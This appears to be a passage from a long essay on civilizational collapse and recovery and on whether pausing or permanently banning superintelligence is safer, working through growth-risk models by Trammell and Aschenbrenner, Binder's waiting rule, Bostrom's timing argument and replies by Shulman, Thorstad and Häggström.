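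Survivors might also reject the technology that had ruined their ancestors. This would prevent industry permanently only if every group kept rejecting it for thousands of years, and any group that adopted it would become richer and stronger than the others. The same competition may favor conquerors. Kemp found that the rise of empires was usually bloodier than their fall, and *The people's history of collapse* warns that a new global empire could eventually emerge after a collapse.

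Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but can't be ruled out. In a comment on a post by the video channel A Happier World, he said the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's. A society could regain electricity and vaccines without restoring democracy or abolishing slavery.

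### What a smaller or stagnant civilization changes

Geruso and Spears warn that a smaller population can withstand fewer deaths. A disaster today would have to kill 99.999% of people to reach the range where Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than survival. If humanity had shrunk to ten million people, killing 99.2% of them would be enough.

Rare skills would disappear sooner. Suppose that one person in 100,000 knows how to run a particular industrial process, and a disaster kills 99% of people at random. About 800 of these experts would survive from a population of eight billion before the disaster, but only about one from a population of ten million.

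A shrinking world would also have an older population, with fewer people able to have children. One commenter on Rodriguez's draft worried that birth rates might stay below replacement after a collapse. Low birth rates seem unlikely to last, since contraceptives would run out and children would be useful on farms. A long decline would help survivors rebuild in one way, by leaving more salvageable metal for each of them.

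How much easily mined coal would be left for rebuilding depends on how much the civilization burns before it collapses. If the population shrank by 1% a year and coal use per person stayed the same, all future coal use would total 100 times this year's. If surface mines kept supplying the same share as today, this would use about 6,600 of the 6,800 exajoules left in them. If coal use per person also fell by 2% a year, it would use only about 2,200 exajoules. A stagnant society that stayed dependent on coal could therefore use up the coal that its successors could mine most easily, while one that switched to solar, wind or nuclear power would leave most of it in the ground. The *End Notes* caution that coal is hard to replace in making steel and cement, and that future demand is uncertain.

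Repeated collapses would make recovery harder each time. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or a few times, but is much less confident that there are enough to rebuild many times. Even if each recovery had a 95% chance of success, the chance of recovering five times in a row would be 77%, and of recovering ten times in a row, 60%.

A first collapse would also be evidence that civilizations like ours are fragile. In an example from the *End Notes*, someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk of collapse in a century is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 40%, which makes the overall risk about 5%. If a collapse then happens, the 40% figure becomes much more likely to be right, and they should put the risk of a second collapse, in the century after recovery, at about 33%.

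### AI tools after a collapse

An AI model that survived on a laptop could be easier to use than a library for someone who doesn't know which book to open. A farmer could use it to find out why the wheat was turning yellow, or how to make soap from materials in the house. People can already download small general models that run on ordinary laptops without an internet connection.

Electricity wouldn't be the main problem. A laptop that draws 60 watts for ten hours a day uses about 220 kilowatt-hours a year, so the windmill in Rodriguez's example could power more than 200 of them. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could run a much stronger model than a laptop could. Running continuously, it would use about 88,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which a small dam could supply.

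Replacing the hardware would be far harder. Chip factories would be among the last things to return because they need extremely pure materials and some of the most complicated machines ever built. If survivors collected a million working laptops and a tenth of those still working failed each year, about 5,000 would work after 50 years and about 27 after a century. Careful storage would help, but most estimates of recovery time are far longer than a century. The stored copies of the models would also decay unless someone kept copying them to new drives.

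AI could therefore help most during the first few decades, when survivors were choosing crops, repairing generators and teaching children who had never seen a factory. Survivors could preserve some of that help by copying the most useful answers onto paper, but they would have to check the answers first because language models make mistakes. Checking would matter most for advice such as drug doses, where an error could kill someone.

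Reliance on AI before a collapse could leave people less able to cope with one. Hao and colleagues found that scientific teams that used AI had fewer junior members. If hospitals and engineering firms also had fewer junior staff, fewer people would learn their trades by hand, and hardly any survivors might be able to work without the machines. Stored models would preserve much of the written knowledge, but they couldn't give people the physical feel for a task such as welding.

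Recovery would also depend on the kind of AI the civilization had allowed. A society with only narrow AI would have little to consult, since a hurricane model is useless without satellites and a protein model is not much use without a laboratory. Under a freeze, people would have general models, and because these never changed, copies could spread to millions of ordinary computers over the decades. However, the plan by Scher and colleagues would confine large clusters to monitored sites, so the strongest models might run in only a few places, which a war could destroy. Governments could reduce that risk by storing laptops, models and spare parts in dry vaults in several countries, along with printed manuals in case there is no electricity.

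## Whether standing still is safer than going on

A civilization that never builds superintelligence avoids that danger but still faces the risks from nuclear weapons, pathogen laboratories and future inventions. Whether it is safer overall depends on how fast those other risks add up and how much safer superintelligence would become if people waited to build it.

### Why stopping does not stop the risk

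In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that stagnation isn't safe if any risky technology already exists, because people stay exposed to it. Economists who weigh growth against existential risk have often assumed instead that a world without new technology is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that growth can lower the total risk by bringing protective technology sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for safety.

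An earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), works through the model. Let *h* be the yearly chance of a human-made existential catastrophe, and suppose it depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The chance of surviving forever is *e*<sup>−*X*</sup>, where *X* is the sum of *h* over all future years. If technology passes through each level once, that sum is

*X* = ∫ *h*(*A*)/*Ȧ* d*A*,

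where *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology advances. The speed is in the denominator, so a civilization that moves faster through a dangerous stage takes less risk there. If the hazard is 0.2% a year during a stage that lasts 50 years, the stage adds 0.1 to *X*, or about a 10% chance of catastrophe. Crossing it in 25 years adds half as much.

If technology stops, the hazard rate *h* stays at some positive level forever and the cumulative hazard *X* grows without limit, so a catastrophe is certain eventually. Going back to a safer era wouldn't help for long. A world reset to 1924 would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if it were reset enough times, one of them would presumably end in nuclear war.

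So far nothing in the model gives a reason to expect later technology to be safer. If it isn't, *X* is infinite at any speed and catastrophe is certain anyway. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety. In their simulation,

*h* = 0.00012 × *A* × *x*<sup>2</sup>,

where *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep. New technology always raises the hazard if *x* stays the same, but halving *x* cuts the hazard by three quarters.

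At first people are poor enough that the planner gives up nothing for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner starts to buy safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today, peaks at a little under 0.2% in about 25 years, then declines slowly. The simulated civilization has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

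Solving their equations gives the following chances of surviving to particular dates, compared with those of a world that stands still at a constant hazard of 0.1% a year.

| Years from now | Frozen at today's hazard | Growing, with optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 86% |
| 300 | 74% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 66% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 65% |

Even in this model, standing still is safer for about three centuries. The argument against standing still depends on caring about what happens after that, and on nobody being able to restart growth before then.

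### Where the result fails

How much consumption the planner will give up for safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number γ (gamma). When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a standard estimate, at which doubling consumption cuts that value by about 65%. Long-term survival is possible in the model only if γ is greater than 1, because otherwise the hazard never falls fast enough.

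Lasting safety also requires fast growth. With the simulation's numbers, if technology grows only as a power of time, that power has to be greater than five. In Jones's model with a constant population, ideas eventually grow as the cube root of time. A civilization with a steady population and no ceiling on income could therefore still grow too slowly for lasting safety.

By about 125 years from now, the planner is also giving up roughly 70% of what people could consume. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on existential risk in 2020, or around a millionth of its income. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the real effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and work on smaller disasters, but the real figure is still far below 70%.

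The result also applies only to technology as a whole. If vaccines come sooner and tools for making pathogens don't, the world is safer than if both come sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they aren't arguing against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main benefits they expect from growth. A ban on superintelligence restricts one technology, so their result counts against it only to the extent that it slows down others. And a society whose consumption has stopped growing could still keep reducing its hazard by improving its vaccines and treaties.

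Their model of the hazard also leaves out the danger of trying a new technology, as opposed to the danger of having it. They call this transition risk, and superintelligence is the obvious example. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk no matter how soon it follows the last one, speeding up changes only when those risks are taken, while stopping avoids the risks of the remaining experiments.

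If hurried experiments are more dangerous, there is a best speed. Let *v* be the speed of progress, with today's speed equal to 1. Suppose existing technology adds a risk *a* each year and new experiments add *bv*<sup>2</sup>. Crossing a given stretch of technology takes a time proportional to 1/*v*, so the total risk along the way is proportional to

*a*/*v* + *bv*,

which is lowest when *v* = √(*a*/*b*). If experiments at today's speed are four times as dangerous as existing technology, the safest speed is half of today's. If they are a quarter as dangerous, it is twice today's. The safest speed is zero only if *a* is zero. The 2025 paper reaches the same conclusion in a passage quoted by a business blog, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026): the risk-minimizing growth rate may be finite, but with any risk from existing technology "it remains positive".

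2PM concludes from this that caution should guide the direction of progress rather than slow it down. That goes too far, since under the formula slowing down is better when experiments are dangerous enough. The conclusion also treats progress as continuous. If one experiment is much riskier than all the others, a civilization might do best to postpone that one and continue the rest at full speed.

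### Shulman's objection to the planner

Aschenbrenner began this work with a 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Carl Shulman, who also studies existential risk, objected to it on the EA Forum. He thinks the draft assumes away nearly all of the problem by having a single planner trade consumption against danger for the whole world. Such a planner would spend nothing on fighting nuclear wars, so there would be no nuclear arsenals. After SARS, the planner would have paid for enough disease surveillance and protective equipment to stop COVID-19 early.

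Real governments get only a fraction of the benefit when they make the world safer. If a country has 4% of the world's people, and a safety measure costing $10 billion is worth $100 billion to humanity, the country's own share is $4 billion, so it may well decide not to pay. Politicians also think about their term of office. Governments build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered by a rival, and that fear doesn't go away when people get richer. Shulman thinks humanity could have both low risk and high consumption if it solved these problems, and that wealth isn't the deciding factor while they remain unsolved.

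The Kuznets curve argument has a serious problem if safety comes from slow political learning rather than from wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, and they give an example in which safety institutions improve on their own schedule. After *t* years, these institutions divide the hazard by (1 + *t*)<sup>2</sup>, while technology multiplies it by (1 + *t*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If *k* is 0.5, the total risk is finite and civilization may survive. If faster growth raises *k* to 1.5, catastrophe becomes certain. Arms control treaties look more like political learning, although rich countries do regulate drugs, cars and factories more strictly than poor ones.

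Shulman's objection also applies to a ban on superintelligence. Governments that can't cooperate well enough to pay for pandemic defenses may not be able to keep one another from building it. If they can enforce a ban, they have already solved much of the problem Shulman describes, and might use the same institutions to reduce the background hazard.

### Thorstad's doubts about a safe period

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimism is a version of the *time of perils* hypothesis, named after a phrase used by the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, humanity is unusually vulnerable now because it has learned to destroy itself but not yet to protect itself, and if it survives the next few centuries, the risk will drop to a low level. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false.

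Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, first assumes that the risk of extinction never changes. If that risk is *r* per century, humanity can expect to survive (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries. That is four centuries if *r* is 20%, and 999 if it is 0.1%. If the risk is high now, humanity can expect a very long future only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterward is very low. At 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two dangerous centuries, a 33% chance of surviving five, and an 11% chance of surviving ten. If it survives and the risk then falls only to 1% per century, it can expect about 99 more centuries, far short of the hundreds of millions of years that longtermists hope for.

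According to a summary of Thorstad's later paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils. But in the 2019–20 model, the danger came from consumption, whereas the most worrying risks, such as engineered pathogens, seem to come from technology itself, so consuming less wouldn't reduce them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the newer model answers this, because its hazard rises with technology. That meets the objection as stated, but the newer model also assumes that people can always lower the hazard by keeping their consumption constant and spending all further gains on safety. If a technology lets a few people with a small laboratory kill billions, it isn't obvious that any amount of spending would be enough.

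If Thorstad is right, neither growing nor standing still can make civilization safe, so what matters is how long it lasts. A civilization that stands still at a constant risk of 0.1% a year lasts about 1,000 years on average, while one that grows into a permanent risk of 20% per century lasts about 450. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also allows acceleration to shorten civilization's life expectancy when γ is less than 1. Doubts about a safe future therefore strengthen the case for standing still, provided that civilization stops before the most dangerous technologies arrive.

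### Adding up the background hazard

At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving *n* years is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 90% after about 105 years. A civilization that waits that long takes as much risk as one that builds superintelligence today with a 10% chance of killing everyone. People who want to build soon can argue that waiting longer than a century adds more risk than it avoids.

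The 105-year figure depends heavily on the assumed annual risk of 0.1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose that rate to match one in the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate policy, where it was also an assumption. Natural disasters contribute almost nothing to the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of less than one in 870,000 a year. For human-made risks, a commenter on the 2019 draft started from Ord's estimate of roughly 19% for this century, removed unaligned AI and unforeseen dangers, reduced the figure for engineered pandemics, and arrived at between 0.3% and 4% for the century. At those rates, a 10% risk would take about 260 to 3,500 years to accumulate.

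Trammell replied in the same discussion that most of Ord's figure comes from technology that doesn't exist yet. He guessed that if the current hazard is 1% per century, most of it comes from things like existing nuclear stockpiles and climate instability, and that ending all research might lower it only to 0.8%. This supports the claim that stopping doesn't remove the danger, but it also makes the danger of waiting look small, because at 0.8% per century the cumulative risk takes about 1,300 years to reach 10%.

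The comparison assumes that a successful superintelligence removes the background hazard entirely. If it only halves the hazard, because people still have enemies and weapons, the break-even time doubles to about 210 years. The comparison also assumes that a tool-only civilization never gets safer by itself. If its hazard started at 0.1% and fell by 1% a year, the total risk for all future time would be about 9.5%. Waiting forever would then be slightly safer than taking the 10% gamble.

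A ban also creates its own risk. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that somebody breaks it and builds superintelligence in a hurry, with even odds of disaster. That adds 0.25 percentage points a year to the background hazard, so the cumulative risk reaches 10% in 30 years instead of 105.

### When to stop waiting

The most important assumption is that the one-time risk stays at 10%. If researchers can make superintelligence safer, the question is how long to wait before building it, rather than whether to build it now or never. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives a rule for how long to wait.

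Let *h* be the background hazard and *p*(*t*) the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if people launch it in year *t*. Assume that success ends all further risk. The chance that everything goes well is the chance of surviving until the launch times the chance that the launch succeeds:

*Q*(*t*) = *e*<sup>−*ht*</sup>(1 − *p*(*t*))

Taking logarithms and differentiating shows that waiting a little longer raises *Q* as long as

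−*p*′(*t*)/(1 − *p*(*t*)) > *h*.

The left side is the yearly fall in launch risk divided by the chance of success. If the launch risk is 20% and a year of research would reduce it to 19%, the left side is 1/80, or 1.25%. That is more than twelve times a background hazard of 0.1%, so waiting is better. If the risk is 1% and another year would reduce it to 0.95%, the left side is about 0.05%, which is below the background hazard, so launching is better.

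When the launch risk falls at a steady rate *k*, so that *p*(*t*) = *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*kt*</sup>, the rule is to launch once that risk is down to *h*/(*h* + *k*). In Binder's example, the background hazard *h* is 0.1% and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, so the threshold is about 1%.

| Rate at which launch risk falls | Launch when it reaches | Wait if it is 20% today |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 0.3% | 14 years |
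| 10% a year | 1% | 30 years |
| 3% a year | 3% | 61 years |
| 1% a year | 9% | 79 years |
| 0.1% a year | 50% | none |

The waits are long but finite. They are longest when safety research makes slow but real progress. If it makes almost no progress, there is no reason to wait, although someone who doubts that successful superintelligence would remove the background hazard might then prefer never to launch. Justifying a permanent ban requires a doubt of this kind, or a reason to reject superintelligence even if it is safe.

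The value of *k* is much more uncertain than the table suggests, because nobody can yet measure the risk that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, let alone how fast that risk is falling. A strict freeze might also reduce *k*, because safety researchers could study only weaker systems and would have to guess how their methods would carry over to more capable ones.

### Bostrom's case for people now alive

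The waiting rule counts only the survival of civilization. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) instead judges timing by what is best for the people living today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Bostrom, who wrote the original work on existential risk, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

The simplest version offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy when

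(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%.

The threshold is so high because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33%. The calculation also treats a year of life in the distant future as being as valuable as next year, and a gamble as being as good as a certainty with the same average. Bostrom acknowledges that most people would turn down a coin toss between death and a doubled lifespan.

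Later versions of the model relax these assumptions and let people wait for safety to improve. In these versions, the best delay is usually a few years, or longer when the initial risk is very high. The waiting rule shows why. A person with 40 years left faces a hazard of roughly 2.5% a year, 25 times the background hazard in the earlier example. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, that person should accept the launch once the risk is down to about 19%, whereas someone who cares only about civilization's survival should wait until it reaches 1%. This gap accounts for much of the disagreement about timing, even among people who agree on how dangerous superintelligence is.

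Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters. He expects safety work to go fastest just after a system capable of general intelligence exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use its help. For many settings of the model, the best plan is therefore to develop the capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A tool-only civilization stops before anyone has such a system. It misses the period of rapid safety progress, but it also doesn't have to contain a superhuman system while companies and governments compete to use it.

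One of Bostrom's results supports the case for tools, because it shows that waiting would do less harm if death rates fell in the meantime. In his example, a treatment arriving within five years cuts age-related decline by 90%. A 50-year delay then does no more harm than a delay of about ten years would at today's death rates. Specialized AI could produce such a treatment, so if Aguirre and Tegmark are right about what tools can do for medicine, the case for hurrying is much weaker. Bostrom warns, though, that new treatments take a long time to test and distribute.

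Some defenders of a smaller civilization hold person-affecting views, which make Bostrom's argument hard for them to avoid. If only people alive today count, they can't justify a tool-only civilization's caution by pointing to the billions who might live later, and they have to explain to an 80-year-old why waiting is worth it. Matthew Barnett makes a similar case in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), based mainly on faster medicine and greater prosperity for billions of people now alive.

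### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström found Bostrom's paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he first objects that the paper leaves out future people, whose importance Bostrom did more than almost anyone to establish. Bostrom says openly that the paper takes only the perspective of existing people and leaves future people for later work. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom make an alarming recommendation while keeping the option of disowning it.

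Häggström also thinks the model misdescribes the people it does count, because many of them care about future generations as well as their own lifespans. Bostrom does consider that the old care about their grandchildren and the young about their grandparents, and concludes that these concerns roughly cancel out. But concern for people born after 2100 isn't offset in this way, because those people can't yet want anything for us. Häggström expects that an average person would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a shot at living to 1,000, and would think it crazy to be asked.

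That may be true, though people's first reactions to unfamiliar medical gambles often change when they get sick. Häggström's remaining point, which doesn't depend on it, is that patients choose whether to have surgery, but nobody has asked most of the world's people whether they want superintelligence. He would require the consent of at least a solid majority of them, and calls Bostrom's silence on the matter shockingly elitist. The surgery comparison makes this omission worse, since surgeons need consent before they operate. But a majority vote to build would still impose the risk on a minority, and a majority vote against building would impose the delay on people who are dying, so consent can't settle who should bear which risk.

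In an online exchange about the go/no-go model, a commenter raised a different objection. If the model gives a delay of three years now, it will give another three when those have passed, because a new set of people will be alive and the model counts only people alive at the time. But this would happen only if safety had not improved. Under the waiting rule, the delay shortens each time because the launch risk has fallen, and it eventually reaches zero.

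Bostrom doesn't treat the results as policy advice, because no one can simply choose when superintelligence arrives, and attempts to delay it may have effects much worse than the delay itself.

### Whether a ban would end

Most of these arguments favor a temporary pause over a permanent one, so it matters whether a civilization that stopped would ever start again. The Statement on Superintelligence makes resuming conditional on broad agreement, Scher and colleagues make it conditional on a solution to alignment, and neither sets a deadline. Requiring broad agreement gives every large group of skeptics something like a veto, and scientists may never agree about the safety of a system that nobody is allowed to build.

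One way a pause could go wrong, according to Bostrom, is that a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban", with governments repeatedly extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. This could happen because inspectors and agency staff would have jobs that depend on the ban, and each government would find it easier to renew the treaty than to take the blame for lifting it. Enforcement might also require controls strong enough to move the world toward totalitarianism, as Thiel fears. A totalitarian government could then stop people from lifting the ban through open debate, even if that had been the plan.

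A little arithmetic shows what hardening would do. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that people lift the ban on good terms, a 0.5% chance that it becomes permanent, and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe from other causes. The chance that they lift it before either of the others happens is

2/(2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 77%.

If the yearly chance of lifting the ban is only 0.2%, the figure drops to 25%. Setting a date for review, or making the ban expire unless governments renew it, could therefore matter as much as the background hazard. But companies could prepare for an expiry date, and governments might let the ban lapse while superintelligence was still dangerous.

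A ban could also end too early or too suddenly. Bostrom notes that chips and algorithms may keep improving while AI development is on hold. When the ban ends, developers could use all those improvements at once, and the jump in capability would be more dangerous than steady progress. In an extreme case, consumer hardware becomes good enough to run a superintelligence, and no treaty can stop people from building one at home. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by restricting research on algorithms as well, but the longer a ban lasts, the more kinds of research it has to cover.

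### Smarter people first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are among the strongest opponents of superintelligence. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty they propose has no time limit, but according to Bostrom, they seem to favor building superintelligence after a very long delay, and suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" to help humanity through the transition.

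The waiting period could be used to produce much more capable researchers. If alignment is too hard for today's researchers, decades more of the same effort may achieve little, but more capable people might succeed. This approach also suits a shrinking society, which could educate a few thousand exceptional people even if it were short of ordinary scientists.

If the first such children were born ten years from now, started work at 25 and needed 20 years to solve the problem, the world would wait 55 years. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the wait would carry a risk of about 5%. For the wait to improve civilization's chance of survival, the team would have to cut a launch risk of 20% to below about 15%, or one of 50% to below about 47%. That is a modest requirement if the team is anywhere near as good as its advocates hope. The wait looks much worse from Bostrom's perspective, because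 most people now alive would be dead by the end of it.

Genetic engineering may not be able to produce such people, since thousands of genes affect intelligence and most have tiny effects. Greater intelligence also doesn't guarantee good judgment or loyalty to everyone else. The team might disagree about whether a system was safe, and the rest of humanity would have trouble checking the team's work, though less than it would have checking a superintelligence's. At least the team's members would be human, would grow up among other people, and would die too if they got it wrong.

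### Losing the ability to resume

A ban could become permanent without anyone wanting it to, if the civilization grew too small or too poor to continue. Jones's model gives a rough idea of how. A population that shrinks by 1% a year will only ever do the equivalent of 100 years of research at today's level. If making superintelligence safe takes 50 years of work at that level, the population finishes in 69 years, and if it takes 90, in 230 years. If it takes more than 100, the population never finishes, and a ban meant to last until the problem is solved is never lifted.

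This limit applies only if the share of people who work on safety stays the same. That share is now so small that a determined government could multiply it many times, and AI tools would help too. Even after two centuries of decline, there would be far more people than a large research program needs. For the first few centuries, neglect is therefore a bigger danger than a lack of people. Researchers tend to leave a field when there is no prospect of its results being used, so a ban on building advanced AI might slowly drive people out of the safety research that is supposed to make it possible to lift the ban.

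Hardware may be harder to keep because very few factories make advanced chips. Under a ban, demand for the most powerful chips would fall, and a shrinking population would reduce the market further. If the last factories closed, people would have to relearn how to run them. A government could pay to keep one factory running, as some governments do with shipyards. That would be impossible after a collapse of the whole industrial economy, and resuming would have to wait until the survivors' descendants had rebuilt almost everything else.

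An aging population might instead favor an earlier launch because, as Bostrom points out, older people have more to gain from one and less to lose if it fails. If the average person had 30 years left rather than 40, the hazard in Bostrom's calculation would rise from 2.5% to about 3.3% a year, and the acceptable launch risk in the example above would rise from 19% to about 24%. An older electorate could therefore lift the ban while the risk was still higher than younger generations would like.
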